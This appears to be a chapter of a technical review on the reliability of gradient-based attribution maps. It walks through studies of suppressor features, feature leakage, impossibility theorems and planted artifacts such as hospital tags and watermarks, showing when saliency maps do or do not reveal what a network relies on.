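In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values and argue that the choice between them depends on the use. Shapley values divide the output among the features by averaging over the orders in which the features become known. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features. For a linear model, it gives each feature its weight times its distance from the mean, which is again (4, −3) in the X-ray example. The observational version keeps the correlations, so a feature gets credit for what its value reveals about the output.

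Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the explanation, the observational version still gave it credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Crediting an unused feature would mislead a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. In an experiment on loan data, changing the features ranked highest by the interventional version lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those ranked highest by the observational version. The observational version was better at finding genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational version recovered more of the 40 from a sparse linear model.

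Even the observational version gives the suppressor some credit. For the patient with S = 3, the expected output is about 0.76 if we know only that X₁ is 4, and 0 if we know only X₂. If we know both, the output is 1. Averaged over the two possible orders of learning the features, the bone (X₁) gets 0.88 and the strip (X₂) gets 0.12.

The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues recommend for linear models, does give the suppressor a score of 0. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for the bone and 0 for the strip. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends this idea to non-linear models. But Pattern can give a high score to a feature the network doesn't use. Suppose a network uses only the joint, in a dataset where most arthritic knees carry a hospital tag. The tag then covaries with the network's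 output, so Pattern gives it a high score. This would falsely suggest to an engineer that the network relies on the tag, even though removing it wouldn't change the output.

Her question is about the network, so the faithful reading is the right one for her, although Haufe and colleagues are right that a high score doesn't make the strip a sign of disease. A bright strip should prompt her to ask what the network uses it for. If she assumed it was a shortcut and cropped it out, accuracy would fall by 31 percentage points. If she ignored it, she might be surprised by the same drop at a hospital whose software paints the strip black, which would make X₂ 0.

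It is also ambiguous whether the network "uses" the strip. Editing only the strip in a stored image changes the network's output, but if a technician raises the exposure, the bone and the strip both get brighter and the output stays the same. The strip gets a high score because the network is removing the effect of the exposure. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that a high score for sex or race may mean that a model is correcting for that attribute rather than predicting from it.

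### Equal probabilities, different maps

With a suppressor, the feature does at least affect the prediction. A gradient map can also highlight a feature that has no effect on any of the network's probabilities, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The reason is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. If fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i, its probability is

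pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Now add the same function g(x) to every logit. Each exponential gets multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(fᵢ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

The probabilities are the same for every input, but the gradient of the logit has changed from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, ∇g can create a bright patch almost anywhere in the attribution map.

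For example, let k measure how narrow the joint is and t how bright the hospital tag is. One network has the logits k for arthritis and −k for a healthy knee, and another has k + 5t and −k + 5t. Both give the same probabilities, which don't depend on the tag. But the gradient of the arthritis logit with respect to the tag is 0 in the first network and 5 in the second, five times the gradient for the joint. A shared term can also cause the opposite error by canceling the tag's gradient in the arthritis logit even though the tag does change the probabilities.

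Training does little to determine g, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities, which are the same for every g. More generally, a network's attribution maps can be changed without changing its predictions.

In the two-class case there is a simple remedy, which is to take the gradient of the difference between the two logits. This difference is 2k in both networks, so the tag gets 0. The gradient of the loss works for any number of classes:

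∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

Adding g changes the loss gradient by −∇g + ∇g · Σⱼ pⱼ, which is 0 because the probabilities sum to 1. But Srinivas and Fleuret note that loss gradients are close to 0 when the network is very confident, so noise can easily obscure them. In a network that uses a separate sigmoid to turn each logit into its own probability, adding g to the logits would change the probabilities, because each probability determines its logit.

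Although logit gradients can be almost anything, they often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because logits also act as a rough model of what the images in each class look like. The gradient of a logit would then show which changes make an image more typical of its class, rather than what separates that class from the others.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training some networks to match the distribution of the images more closely and one to match it less closely. The closer the match, the better the gradient maps identified pixels the network didn't need. Maps from the better-matched networks even identified the pixels an ordinary network didn't need more accurately than that network's own gradients did. This is strange if a gradient map is supposed to describe the particular network it came from. They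 advise avoiding explanations based on logit gradients where possible.

### An uninformative block that lights up

These arguments leave open whether ordinary training produces misleading maps. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with a dataset they called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains the same square with lines through it for both classes. The digit is on top in half of the images.

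The trained networks got 99.99 per cent of the test images right. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel in the null block to 0, the predicted class stayed the same for almost every image. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the null block. Maps from Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted both. Occlusion covers patches of the image and records how the output changes.

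Shah and colleagues' explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that the map for one image also highlights places where the signal appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. The null block then stayed dark in the maps from all of these methods.

They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting. Suppose an image has ten blocks, and the signal is always in one of the first five. For a very wide network with one hidden layer and little noise in the data, there is an optimal classifier (one that separates the classes by the largest margin) whose gradient has the same size in each of the first five blocks and is 0 in the other five. So in any image, four of the five highlighted blocks contain no signal. The theorem covers only the gradient of the loss in this kind of network, not deep networks in general, but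 it shows that leakage can occur even when training finds an optimal classifier.

The null block may still have some influence on the network's output. The check with blank blocks compared predicted classes, and an almost perfect classifier can keep its prediction while its logit changes. The occlusion maps suggest that the logit did change. A network that has to look for a digit in both places may well respond a little to anything in either place. Still, the experiment refutes the natural reading of the map, that the highlighted block is a reason for this image's diagnosis.

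Radiology images resemble BlockMNIST in that signs of disease can appear in different places. A shadow on a chest X-ray may be in the upper left lung of one patient and the lower right lung of another. If a cable lies across the first patient's lower right lung, leakage could make the map highlight the cable because other patients have shadows there. An engineer might then wrongly report that the network relies on cables. Leakage could also highlight healthy tissue, which could falsely reassure the engineer.

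Shah and colleagues looked for a similar problem in ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the correct attribution map. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest, and trained new networks on the resulting images. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when they kept less than about 40 per cent of the pixels, the new networks did better with the smallest-gradient pixels than with the largest-gradient ones. This measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used, so the BlockMNIST result is easier to interpret.

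Leakage largely disappeared in networks that Shah and colleagues trained to resist small input changes designed to cause errors. The gradient maps of these networks highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. A gradient map's trustworthiness therefore depends partly on the network's training, though Shah and colleagues leave open why this kind of training helps.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

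Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two popular requirements for attribution formulas stand in the way of a better formula that might fix these problems. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both requirements.

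Suppose a model's only input feature is x, the brightness of the hospital tag, with x = 1 in the image and a baseline of 0. Completeness then requires the attribution score for x to equal the model's output at x = 1 minus its output at x = 0.

| Output as a function of x | Score at x = 1 | Output as x goes from 0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| x | 1 | rises from 0.8 to 1.2 |
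| always 0 | 0 | stays at 0 |
| x up to x = 0.5, then 1 − x | 0 | falls from 0.2 to −0.2 |

Scores of 0 and 1 are both possible whether or not the network responds to moderate changes in the tag's brightness.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for every possible score, under two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the class of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

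Now suppose the engineer adopts some rule for turning the tag's score into a verdict, such as "the network relies on the tag if the score is above 0.3". The rule's sensitivity is its chance of saying yes when the network does respond to the tag, and its specificity is its chance of saying no when the network doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the networks she might have. The theorem states that

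sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, and so does always saying yes, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The scores are no better than random guessing in the sense that no rule based on them alone can guarantee a better result for every network in the class.

The functions in the proof may be rare in practice, so the theorem doesn't show that the verdict is wrong half the time for networks people actually train. It also doesn't cover linear models, for which most methods give the right answer, or plain gradients, which reliably detect whether a sufficiently small change affects the output. And it doesn't apply directly if the engineer asks what would happen if the tag's brightness fell to a baseline of 0, because the baseline is then inside the range she is asking about. In the example with one feature, the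 score is the exact answer to that question. This doesn't hold in general when many pixels interact, because of the limit that Ancona and colleagues proved for removing groups of features.

To test whether trained networks avoid the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attribution scores identified the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

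This is strong evidence against reading much into the score of a single pixel. It is weaker evidence against reading into the scores across a hospital tag, which covers hundreds of pixels, because the image experiments tested only individual pixels. The theorem extends to groups of features, but a visible patch in a map could still carry information that its separate pixels don't. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and answering it by evaluating the network repeatedly on altered inputs.

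### When an artifact closely tracks the disease

Artifacts are most dangerous when they closely track the disease, because a network can then do well with either. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study what happens to rankings of features when the features are collinear, meaning that they strongly correlate with each other. They prove, and have checked with the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

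- It is faithful, so it puts one feature above another whenever the network in question gives it a higher importance score.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when someone trains the network again from a different random start.
- It is complete, so it decides the order of every pair of features. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

The theorem assumes that training can produce networks in which the two features have opposite orders of importance. Suppose a hospital tag appears on nearly all the arthritic knees in a dataset and on few of the healthy ones. One training run might produce a network with an importance of 0.7 for the joint and 0.3 for the tag, and another might reverse these values. Both networks could be equally accurate on this dataset. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both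 networks, so a ranking that is both complete and stable must be wrong about one of them.

Caraker and colleagues report that rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose training many networks, averaging the importance scores and accepting ties. In the example, the joint and the tag would each get 0.5. The average reasonably summarises what this kind of training tends to produce, but it doesn't help the engineer much, because the hospital will use one network. If that network is the one where the tag scores 0.7, the average makes it look safer than it is. For her purposes, stability is the property to give up, because faithful rankings should differ when the networks do.

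The assumption about opposite orders may also fail for a tag and a joint. Caraker and colleagues prove that it holds when the features play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. For neural networks in general, their result applies only if training produces both orders. A tag with sharp white letters may be much easier to learn than a slightly narrowed joint. If so, every training run could favour the tag, and the ranking would be faithful, stable and complete while the network relied on the tag every time.

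## Do the maps find an artifact planted on purpose?

For most networks, nobody knows exactly which features the predictions depend on, so nobody can say whether an attribution map is right. Some researchers get around this by adding an artifact to the training images of one class and training a network on the result. They confirm by intervention that the network relies on the artifact, for example by adding it to new images and seeing whether the predictions change, and then check whether the maps highlight it. The experiment also needs a normal network that doesn't rely on the artifact, to show whether the maps highlight it anyway.

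### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, made photographs in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. They trained a network on these to tell birds from dogs, then tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. It matched 97 per cent of these to the animal paired with that background in training, so it had learned to use the background.

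Adebayo and colleagues scored maps from 15 methods by measuring their structural similarity (SSIM) to a mask that was bright over the background and dark over the animal. Plain gradients scored 0.62, Integrated Gradients 0.70 and Guided Backpropagation 0.58, while random noise scored almost 0. But VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, scored only 0.075. They also tried a second mask, whose bright part copied the method's own map of the background without the animal. VarGrad then scored 0.98, the highest, and every method scored at least 0.78. The second mask is fairer to patchy maps, but because its pattern comes from the method itself, a high score mainly shows that adding the animal changed the map very little.

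Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that the background is not a reliable ground truth here. A network they trained on the same dataset was accurate on the background alone and also on the animal alone. The 97 per cent figure therefore shows that the background is enough for a prediction, but not that the network ignores the animal, and a correct map might highlight both.

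Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. For a normal network, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a network that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the network. They more firmly rejected a network trained on partly wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. They overwhelmingly based this on its predictions, but predictions don't reveal a shortcut that works on the test images.

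### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues ran a stricter experiment in the 2022 paper that introduced the hypothetical engineer. They used hand X-rays for estimating children's bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they planted one of three artifacts in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, a tag reading "MGH" appeared only on the images of children before puberty.

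The researchers measured how much a network relied on an artifact with a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the artifact and that the network assigned to some other class, added the artifact, and calculated the share that the network then assigned to the artifact's class. For example, if they added the tag to 100 X-rays of older children and the network reclassified 90 of them as pre-puberty, the score would be 0.9. They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artifacts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class.

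This is better evidence of reliance than the test with empty backgrounds, because the tag has to override whatever the network gets from the hand. But the hand may still have some influence when the tag is present, even though the experiment's ideal map highlights only the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps in three ways, again using SSIM:

- The known-artifact measure compares the faulty network's map for an image with the artifact to a mask that is bright only over the artifact. A high value is good.
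- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty network's map with the normal network's map for an image without the artifact. A high value is bad, because someone who inspects only clean images would then see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps for an image with the artifact. A variant compares the normal network's map to the mask. High values are bad, because the normal network doesn't rely on the artifact.

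For the tag in the hand X-rays, the results were:

| Method | Faulty network vs mask | Normal network vs mask | Faulty vs normal, tagged images | Faulty vs normal, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Guided Backpropagation matched the mask best whether or not the network relied on the tag. The engineer needs a method that scores high only when the network relies on the tag, so the difference between the first two columns matters more than either column alone. That difference is 0.09 for plain gradients and about 0.2 for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. In the dog photographs the differences were smaller, and for plain gradients the difference went the wrong way, since the normal network's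 maps matched the mask slightly better (0.76) than the faulty network's (0.71).

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods seem to highlight the tag even when the network doesn't rely on it. The SSIM scores alone don't establish this. If two patches are completely dark, their variances and covariance are 0, and the SSIM factor given earlier becomes C / C = 1. A mask for a small tag is dark almost everywhere, so a map that is also mostly dark can get a fairly high score even if it misses the tag. For the same reason, the faulty network's score of 0.65 doesn't by itself prove success. The scores do show that the maps of normal and faulty networks are hard to tell apart by how well they match the tag.

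The stripes gave similar results, but the blur did not. In the hand X-rays, the match between the faulty network's maps and the mask fell to 0.21 for plain gradients, 0.19 for Integrated Gradients and 0.13 for Guided Backpropagation. No method exceeded 0.35 on any dataset. Some of the drop may occur because the blur's mask covers the whole background, which is hard for a speckled map to match. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.70 for gradients and 0.92 for Guided Backpropagation in what appears to be the same comparison. The failure on blur is weak evidence by itself, but Zhou and colleagues found similar problems with other images and another measure.

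### Would clean images give the fault away?

The engineer may inspect only images without the tag. On the cause-for-concern measure, the similarity between the faulty and normal networks' maps was 0.32 to 0.42 across the three datasets for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These maps therefore looked quite different, which on the face of it is a warning, so it is odd that the researchers conclude from this measure that the maps would not warn her. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, gave similar maps for both networks.

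The difference is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between the maps of two normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, so they could have measured this, but they don't report it. Other experiments, in which nobody planted an artifact, suggest that the maps of two normal networks differ at least as much. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same chest X-rays. The two networks' SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of 0.176 when the task was to detect a collapsed lung and 0.270 when it was to detect pneumonia. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two networks on separate subsets of ImageNet and found a similarity of 0.163 for plain gradients and 0.270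 for Integrated Gradients.

The images and architectures differ, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 is clearly within the range that retraining alone can produce. SSIM is also close to 0 for unrelated noise, as Binder and colleagues showed, so speckle could account for much of the difference. The maps do differ, but they would probably differ even without the fault. Adebayo and colleagues are therefore probably right that clean images don't reveal the fault, though not because the maps look the same.

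The engineer is in a worse position than the researchers because she has only one network and no normal one to compare it with. The faulty bone-age network must still use the hand to tell the other four age groups apart, since no tag helps it with those. A map that highlights finger joints in an untagged X-ray could therefore be correct for that X-ray and still give her the wrong impression of the network.

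### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues gave 200 people the task of deciding whether to recommend a dog-breed network. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants heard in advance about possible artifacts and others did not. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, a concept method, takes example images of something a user names, such as a tag, and measures how sensitive a class score is to it. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

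| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the faulty network without a warning, and only the TCAV group rejected it with one. TCAV has an advantage here because it gives users a score for the named artifact, whereas SmoothGrad users have to spot the artifact in a picture.

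The maps did make people less sure of the faulty network. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps rated it 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4, and the difference was statistically significant when they had no warning. SmoothGrad users also rated the faulty network lower than the normal one. Such doubt might be enough if a hospital treats it as a reason to investigate, but not if the hospital needs someone to reject the network. The study can't show how radiologists would do with knee X-rays, since its participants saw images of dogs and most were not experts in machine learning.

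### Varying the amount of contamination

In the experiments so far, networks relied on an artifact either heavily or hardly at all. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, created a range in between, using networks that detected cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays. They added an artifact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the training images with the condition and to none of the others. The artifact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted edge that hid the lower part of the image.

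The test images had the same contamination as the training images, as they would if both came from one hospital. The networks seemed to improve as contamination rose, and at 100 per cent their area under the ROC curve was almost 1. Someone who looked only at test performance would have preferred the network trained on the most contaminated images.

Sun and colleagues measured what share of the artifact's pixels ranked in the top 10 per cent of the image's pixels by attribution score. This share should be near 0 if the training data didn't contain the artifact, and rise as the network relies on it more. They also compared the maps for each image with and without the artifact. These maps should differ if the artifact changes the prediction. Guided Backpropagation got similar results on the first measure whether or not the training data contained the artifact. Grad-CAM, the only other gradient-based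 method in the study, also did poorly.

The result for Guided Backpropagation is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because Sun and colleagues scored only images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the artifact. If adding a tag changes the prediction of a network that never saw tags in training, the tag affected that prediction, and a map that highlights it isn't wrong. But the flat scores are consistent with the hand X-ray results, where Guided Backpropagation maps of a normal network matched the tag's mask fairly well.

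Two other methods did better. One, a variant of SHAP that doesn't use gradients, hides groups of neighbouring pixels in various combinations and reruns the network each time, so it partly performs the intervention that would settle the question. It did extremely well on the tag, which is small enough to fit inside a group, but poorly on the long thin lines. The other, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier. For each disease, it generates a map of the changes that would make the image look like one from the opposite class, then feeds these maps into a simple logistic regression that makes the prediction. It had the best balance across the three artifacts and was the only method to show the lines in a form people could interpret.

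Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing network. Attri-Net can't do this, because it would have to replace the network. Their study left out plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, so its conclusions about gradient-based methods come only from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is poorly suited to a small tag because its cells are coarse.

### Artifacts without a shape

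The blur raises the question of whether maps fail on artifacts that people can't easily see. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a design that removes the ambiguity they had found in the bird and dog pictures. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned every label by a coin flip. Then they altered the images with the new positive label by adding a watermark, blurring, changing the brightness, shifting the hue or adding noise to the pixels. The birds no longer predict the labels, so a network that doesn't use the alteration would average only 50 per cent accuracy. If a network scores above 95 per cent, nearly all of its success must come from the alteration.

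They trained 100 such networks, 70 of which passed that mark, and calculated what share of each map's total score fell within the altered area. The share should have been close to 100 per cent. None of the five methods, which included plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, came close consistently. SHAP did best, putting 69 per cent of its score in the altered area when that area covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have put 40 per cent there.

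Zhou and colleagues also tracked the networks during training. A network that gets more accurate on these images must be relying more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the map should grow. The share clearly grew only for SHAP on watermarks. For other methods and alterations, the trend was slight or noisy. Making an alteration more visible, for instance with a larger watermark font, also had a consistent effect only for SHAP on watermarks. This is a problem because people most need a map when they can't see the artifact.

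In another experiment, the original labels kept some of their meaning. Suppose 80 per cent of the labels are still right. A network that uses only the bird can then get at most 80 per cent accuracy, while one that uses the alteration can get 100. Shapley values give a range for the alteration's share of the credit. If the alteration comes first, it raises accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, a gain of 50 points. If the bird comes first, the alteration adds at least another 20 points. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70 per cent. In general, if a fraction r of the labels is right, the alteration should get at least

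1.5 − r

of the credit. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as one would expect, and plain gradients stayed roughly within the range for images that contained the watermark. For the other alterations, no such pattern appeared. This test is less decisive than the one with random labels, because it assumes that Shapley values are the right way to divide credit, and a gradient doesn't measure credit in that sense.

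The maps were also often better at showing a watermark's presence than its absence. If only positive images carry a watermark, a network can recognise a negative image by the empty space where the watermark would be. A correct map would highlight that space, but an engineer might well dismiss the highlight as noise because there is nothing visible there.

### Shortcuts made of words

In text, researchers can plant a shortcut of exactly one or two words and count how often a method finds them. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted made-up words into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, one word indicated the label. In another, the order of two words indicated it, so neither word was informative alone. They trained two kinds of language model, an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and BERT, a transformer. After training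 on the altered data, both were nearly always right on new texts with the shortcut. When trained on the original data instead, they got only 50 per cent of those texts right, so nothing else in the texts could have given the answer.

Precision here is the share of the shortcut's words that a method ranked at the top. For the ordered pair in short film reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 0.92 for the LSTM but 0.31 for BERT. The size of the gradient had a precision of 0.51 for the LSTM and 1.00 for BERT. Someone who picked the better of these two methods by testing them on one model would have picked the worse one for the other.

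Precision also depended on small details of the calculation. The gradient for a word is a vector, a list of numbers that has to be reduced to one score. Using the vector's Euclidean length gave the precision of 1.00 for BERT. Averaging its entries gave about 0.42, perhaps because positive and negative entries cancel. For Integrated Gradients, precision on the same task was 0.31 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word and 0.14 with its filler for unused positions.

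A method that found an easy shortcut could also do worse on a harder one. Gradient times input always found the single word in the LSTM, but when that word counted only if a second word was also present, the method's precision fell to 0.76 in short reviews and 0.35 in long ones. Each model was trained only once, so the exact figures could shift, but a difference as large as that between 0.31 and 0.92 is unlikely to be chance. These results are a reason to distrust any general claim that one gradient method is best at finding shortcuts.

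### A sheep without its red patch

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. They left the test images unchanged. The network had learned to use the square, so it often mistook sheep without one for cows.

Bacha and George's Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes mainly highlighted the sheep. A person could easily conclude that the network had used the right part of the image but misidentified the animal. The real cause was the missing red square, which the map could not highlight because it was not in the test image.

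Bacha and George found the square by mapping a training image instead. For each image, they calculated how the network's weights would have to change to reduce its error on that image. If a training image and the test image call for similar changes, learning from the first also helps with the second. They measured this with the cosine similarity

S = cos(∇_θ L_test, ∇_θ L_train)

where L is the error on each image and θ stands for the network's weights. They then took the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the most influential training image. This map highlighted the red square. In a further test, they increased the share of sheep with a square. The network got worse at recognising sheep without one, and the maps of training images gave the square more importance.

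This is still a gradient attribution, but it shows where in the training data the network learned the features it used. It works only if the engineer has the training images, which a company that sells a network to a hospital may not provide. The comparison is with a single Grad-CAM map, so it illustrates how maps of test images can mislead but doesn't show how often they do.

### Why the experiments disagree

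Sun and colleagues call the earlier evidence inconclusive because the 2020 study found that maps could reveal a planted background, while the 2022 study found them ineffective. But the plain gradient matched the mask almost equally well in both studies, scoring 0.62 for the background and 0.65 for the tag in the hand X-rays. The conclusions differ largely because the 2022 study also tested the maps on images without the artifact, on networks without the fault, and with people who had not been warned.

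The type of artifact explains another part of the disagreement. A tag has an outline and a fixed place, so a bright patch over it immediately suggests what the network is using. Blur, hue and noise are properties of an area. Even if a map highlighted a blurred background perfectly, it would show which area the network used but not which property of that area, and the engineer might look for an object there. A bamboo forest background is an intermediate case, since it covers much of the image but people can see and name it.

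Whether an inspected image contains the artifact depends on where the image comes from. If the engineer's test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, many will have the tag, and she has a fair chance of seeing the maps highlight it. If she tests the network at a new hospital that doesn't use the tag, she may see only errors and plausible maps, as with the sheep.

Suspicion matters because someone has to choose which images to inspect and which output to explain. For visible artifacts, Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps for the class associated with the suspected artifact, using images that contain it. But Zhou and colleagues point out that an engineer who already suspects the tag can test it more directly by comparing the network's predictions on the same X-rays with and without it. The maps would be most valuable for finding artifacts that nobody has thought of.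 Before anyone relies on them for that, Zhou and colleagues suggest training a network that is certain to use some known artifact, then checking whether the chosen method finds it.

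## How much of a map comes from the image rather than the network?

An edge detector uses a fixed formula, with no training or neural network, to mark the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. In their 2018 study of randomization tests, Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with attribution maps of the same photographs and found that some were strikingly similar. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also changed least when the researchers randomized the network's weights. The edges often fell on parts of the photograph that seemed relevant to the predicted class, so a viewer could easily mistake an edge map for a good explanation.

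The hospital tag is made of white letters on a dark X-ray, so it has very sharp edges. If the engineer's attribution method behaves like an edge detector, it will highlight the tag on every tagged knee X-ray, whether or not the network relies on the tag.

### Edges without any training

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a very small network that slides one filter over the image, applies ReLU to each result and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to units that are on. In an evenly lit area, neighbouring units are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some units are on and others off, so the gradient changes.

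Take a single row of pixels and an arbitrary filter that multiplies each pixel by −3 and its two neighbours by 2. The row is dark (1) on the left and bright (5) on the right:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter result | 1 | 1 | 9 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

Only the unit at the first bright pixel is off, and that pixel gets a gradient of 4. All the other pixels get a gradient with an absolute value of 1. The map shows an edge even though the filter is untrained.

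The 4 is correct, because brightening that pixel would raise the output fastest. But many other filters would also react at this point, so we can learn little from the bright spot about what a particular network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that the same mechanism may operate in networks with many layers, where later layers can also weaken or remove the signal from an edge.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

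*Feature salience* (2026) tests whether conspicuous structure attracts attribution regardless of training. The researchers made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a watermark, a translucent white logo with some text. In the balanced version, half of each had it. The third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random initialisations per split.

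The confounded networks did learn a shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but 0.79 on balanced images and 0.86 on images without watermarks. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three.

To measure attribution, the researchers divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average absolute score of all pixels:

relative importance = (mean |score| in the watermark) / (mean |score| in the image)

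A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels score no higher than average. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12 per cent, so a value of 2 means it accounts for about 24 per cent of the map's total score.

They set out what different explanations of a high value would predict:

- If attribution follows information about the class, the confounded networks should give the watermark clearly more than the other two groups do.
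- If it follows suppression, the balanced networks should also give it a lot, because they may use the watermark to recover the parts of the animal underneath.
- If it follows novelty, only the networks that never saw a watermark in training should give it a lot.
- If it follows salience, meaning how much a structure stands out, all three groups should give it a lot whenever it is in the image.

They also allowed for a mixture of these causes or for something else entirely. For cat pictures with the watermark in a fixed place, the average values were:

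| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

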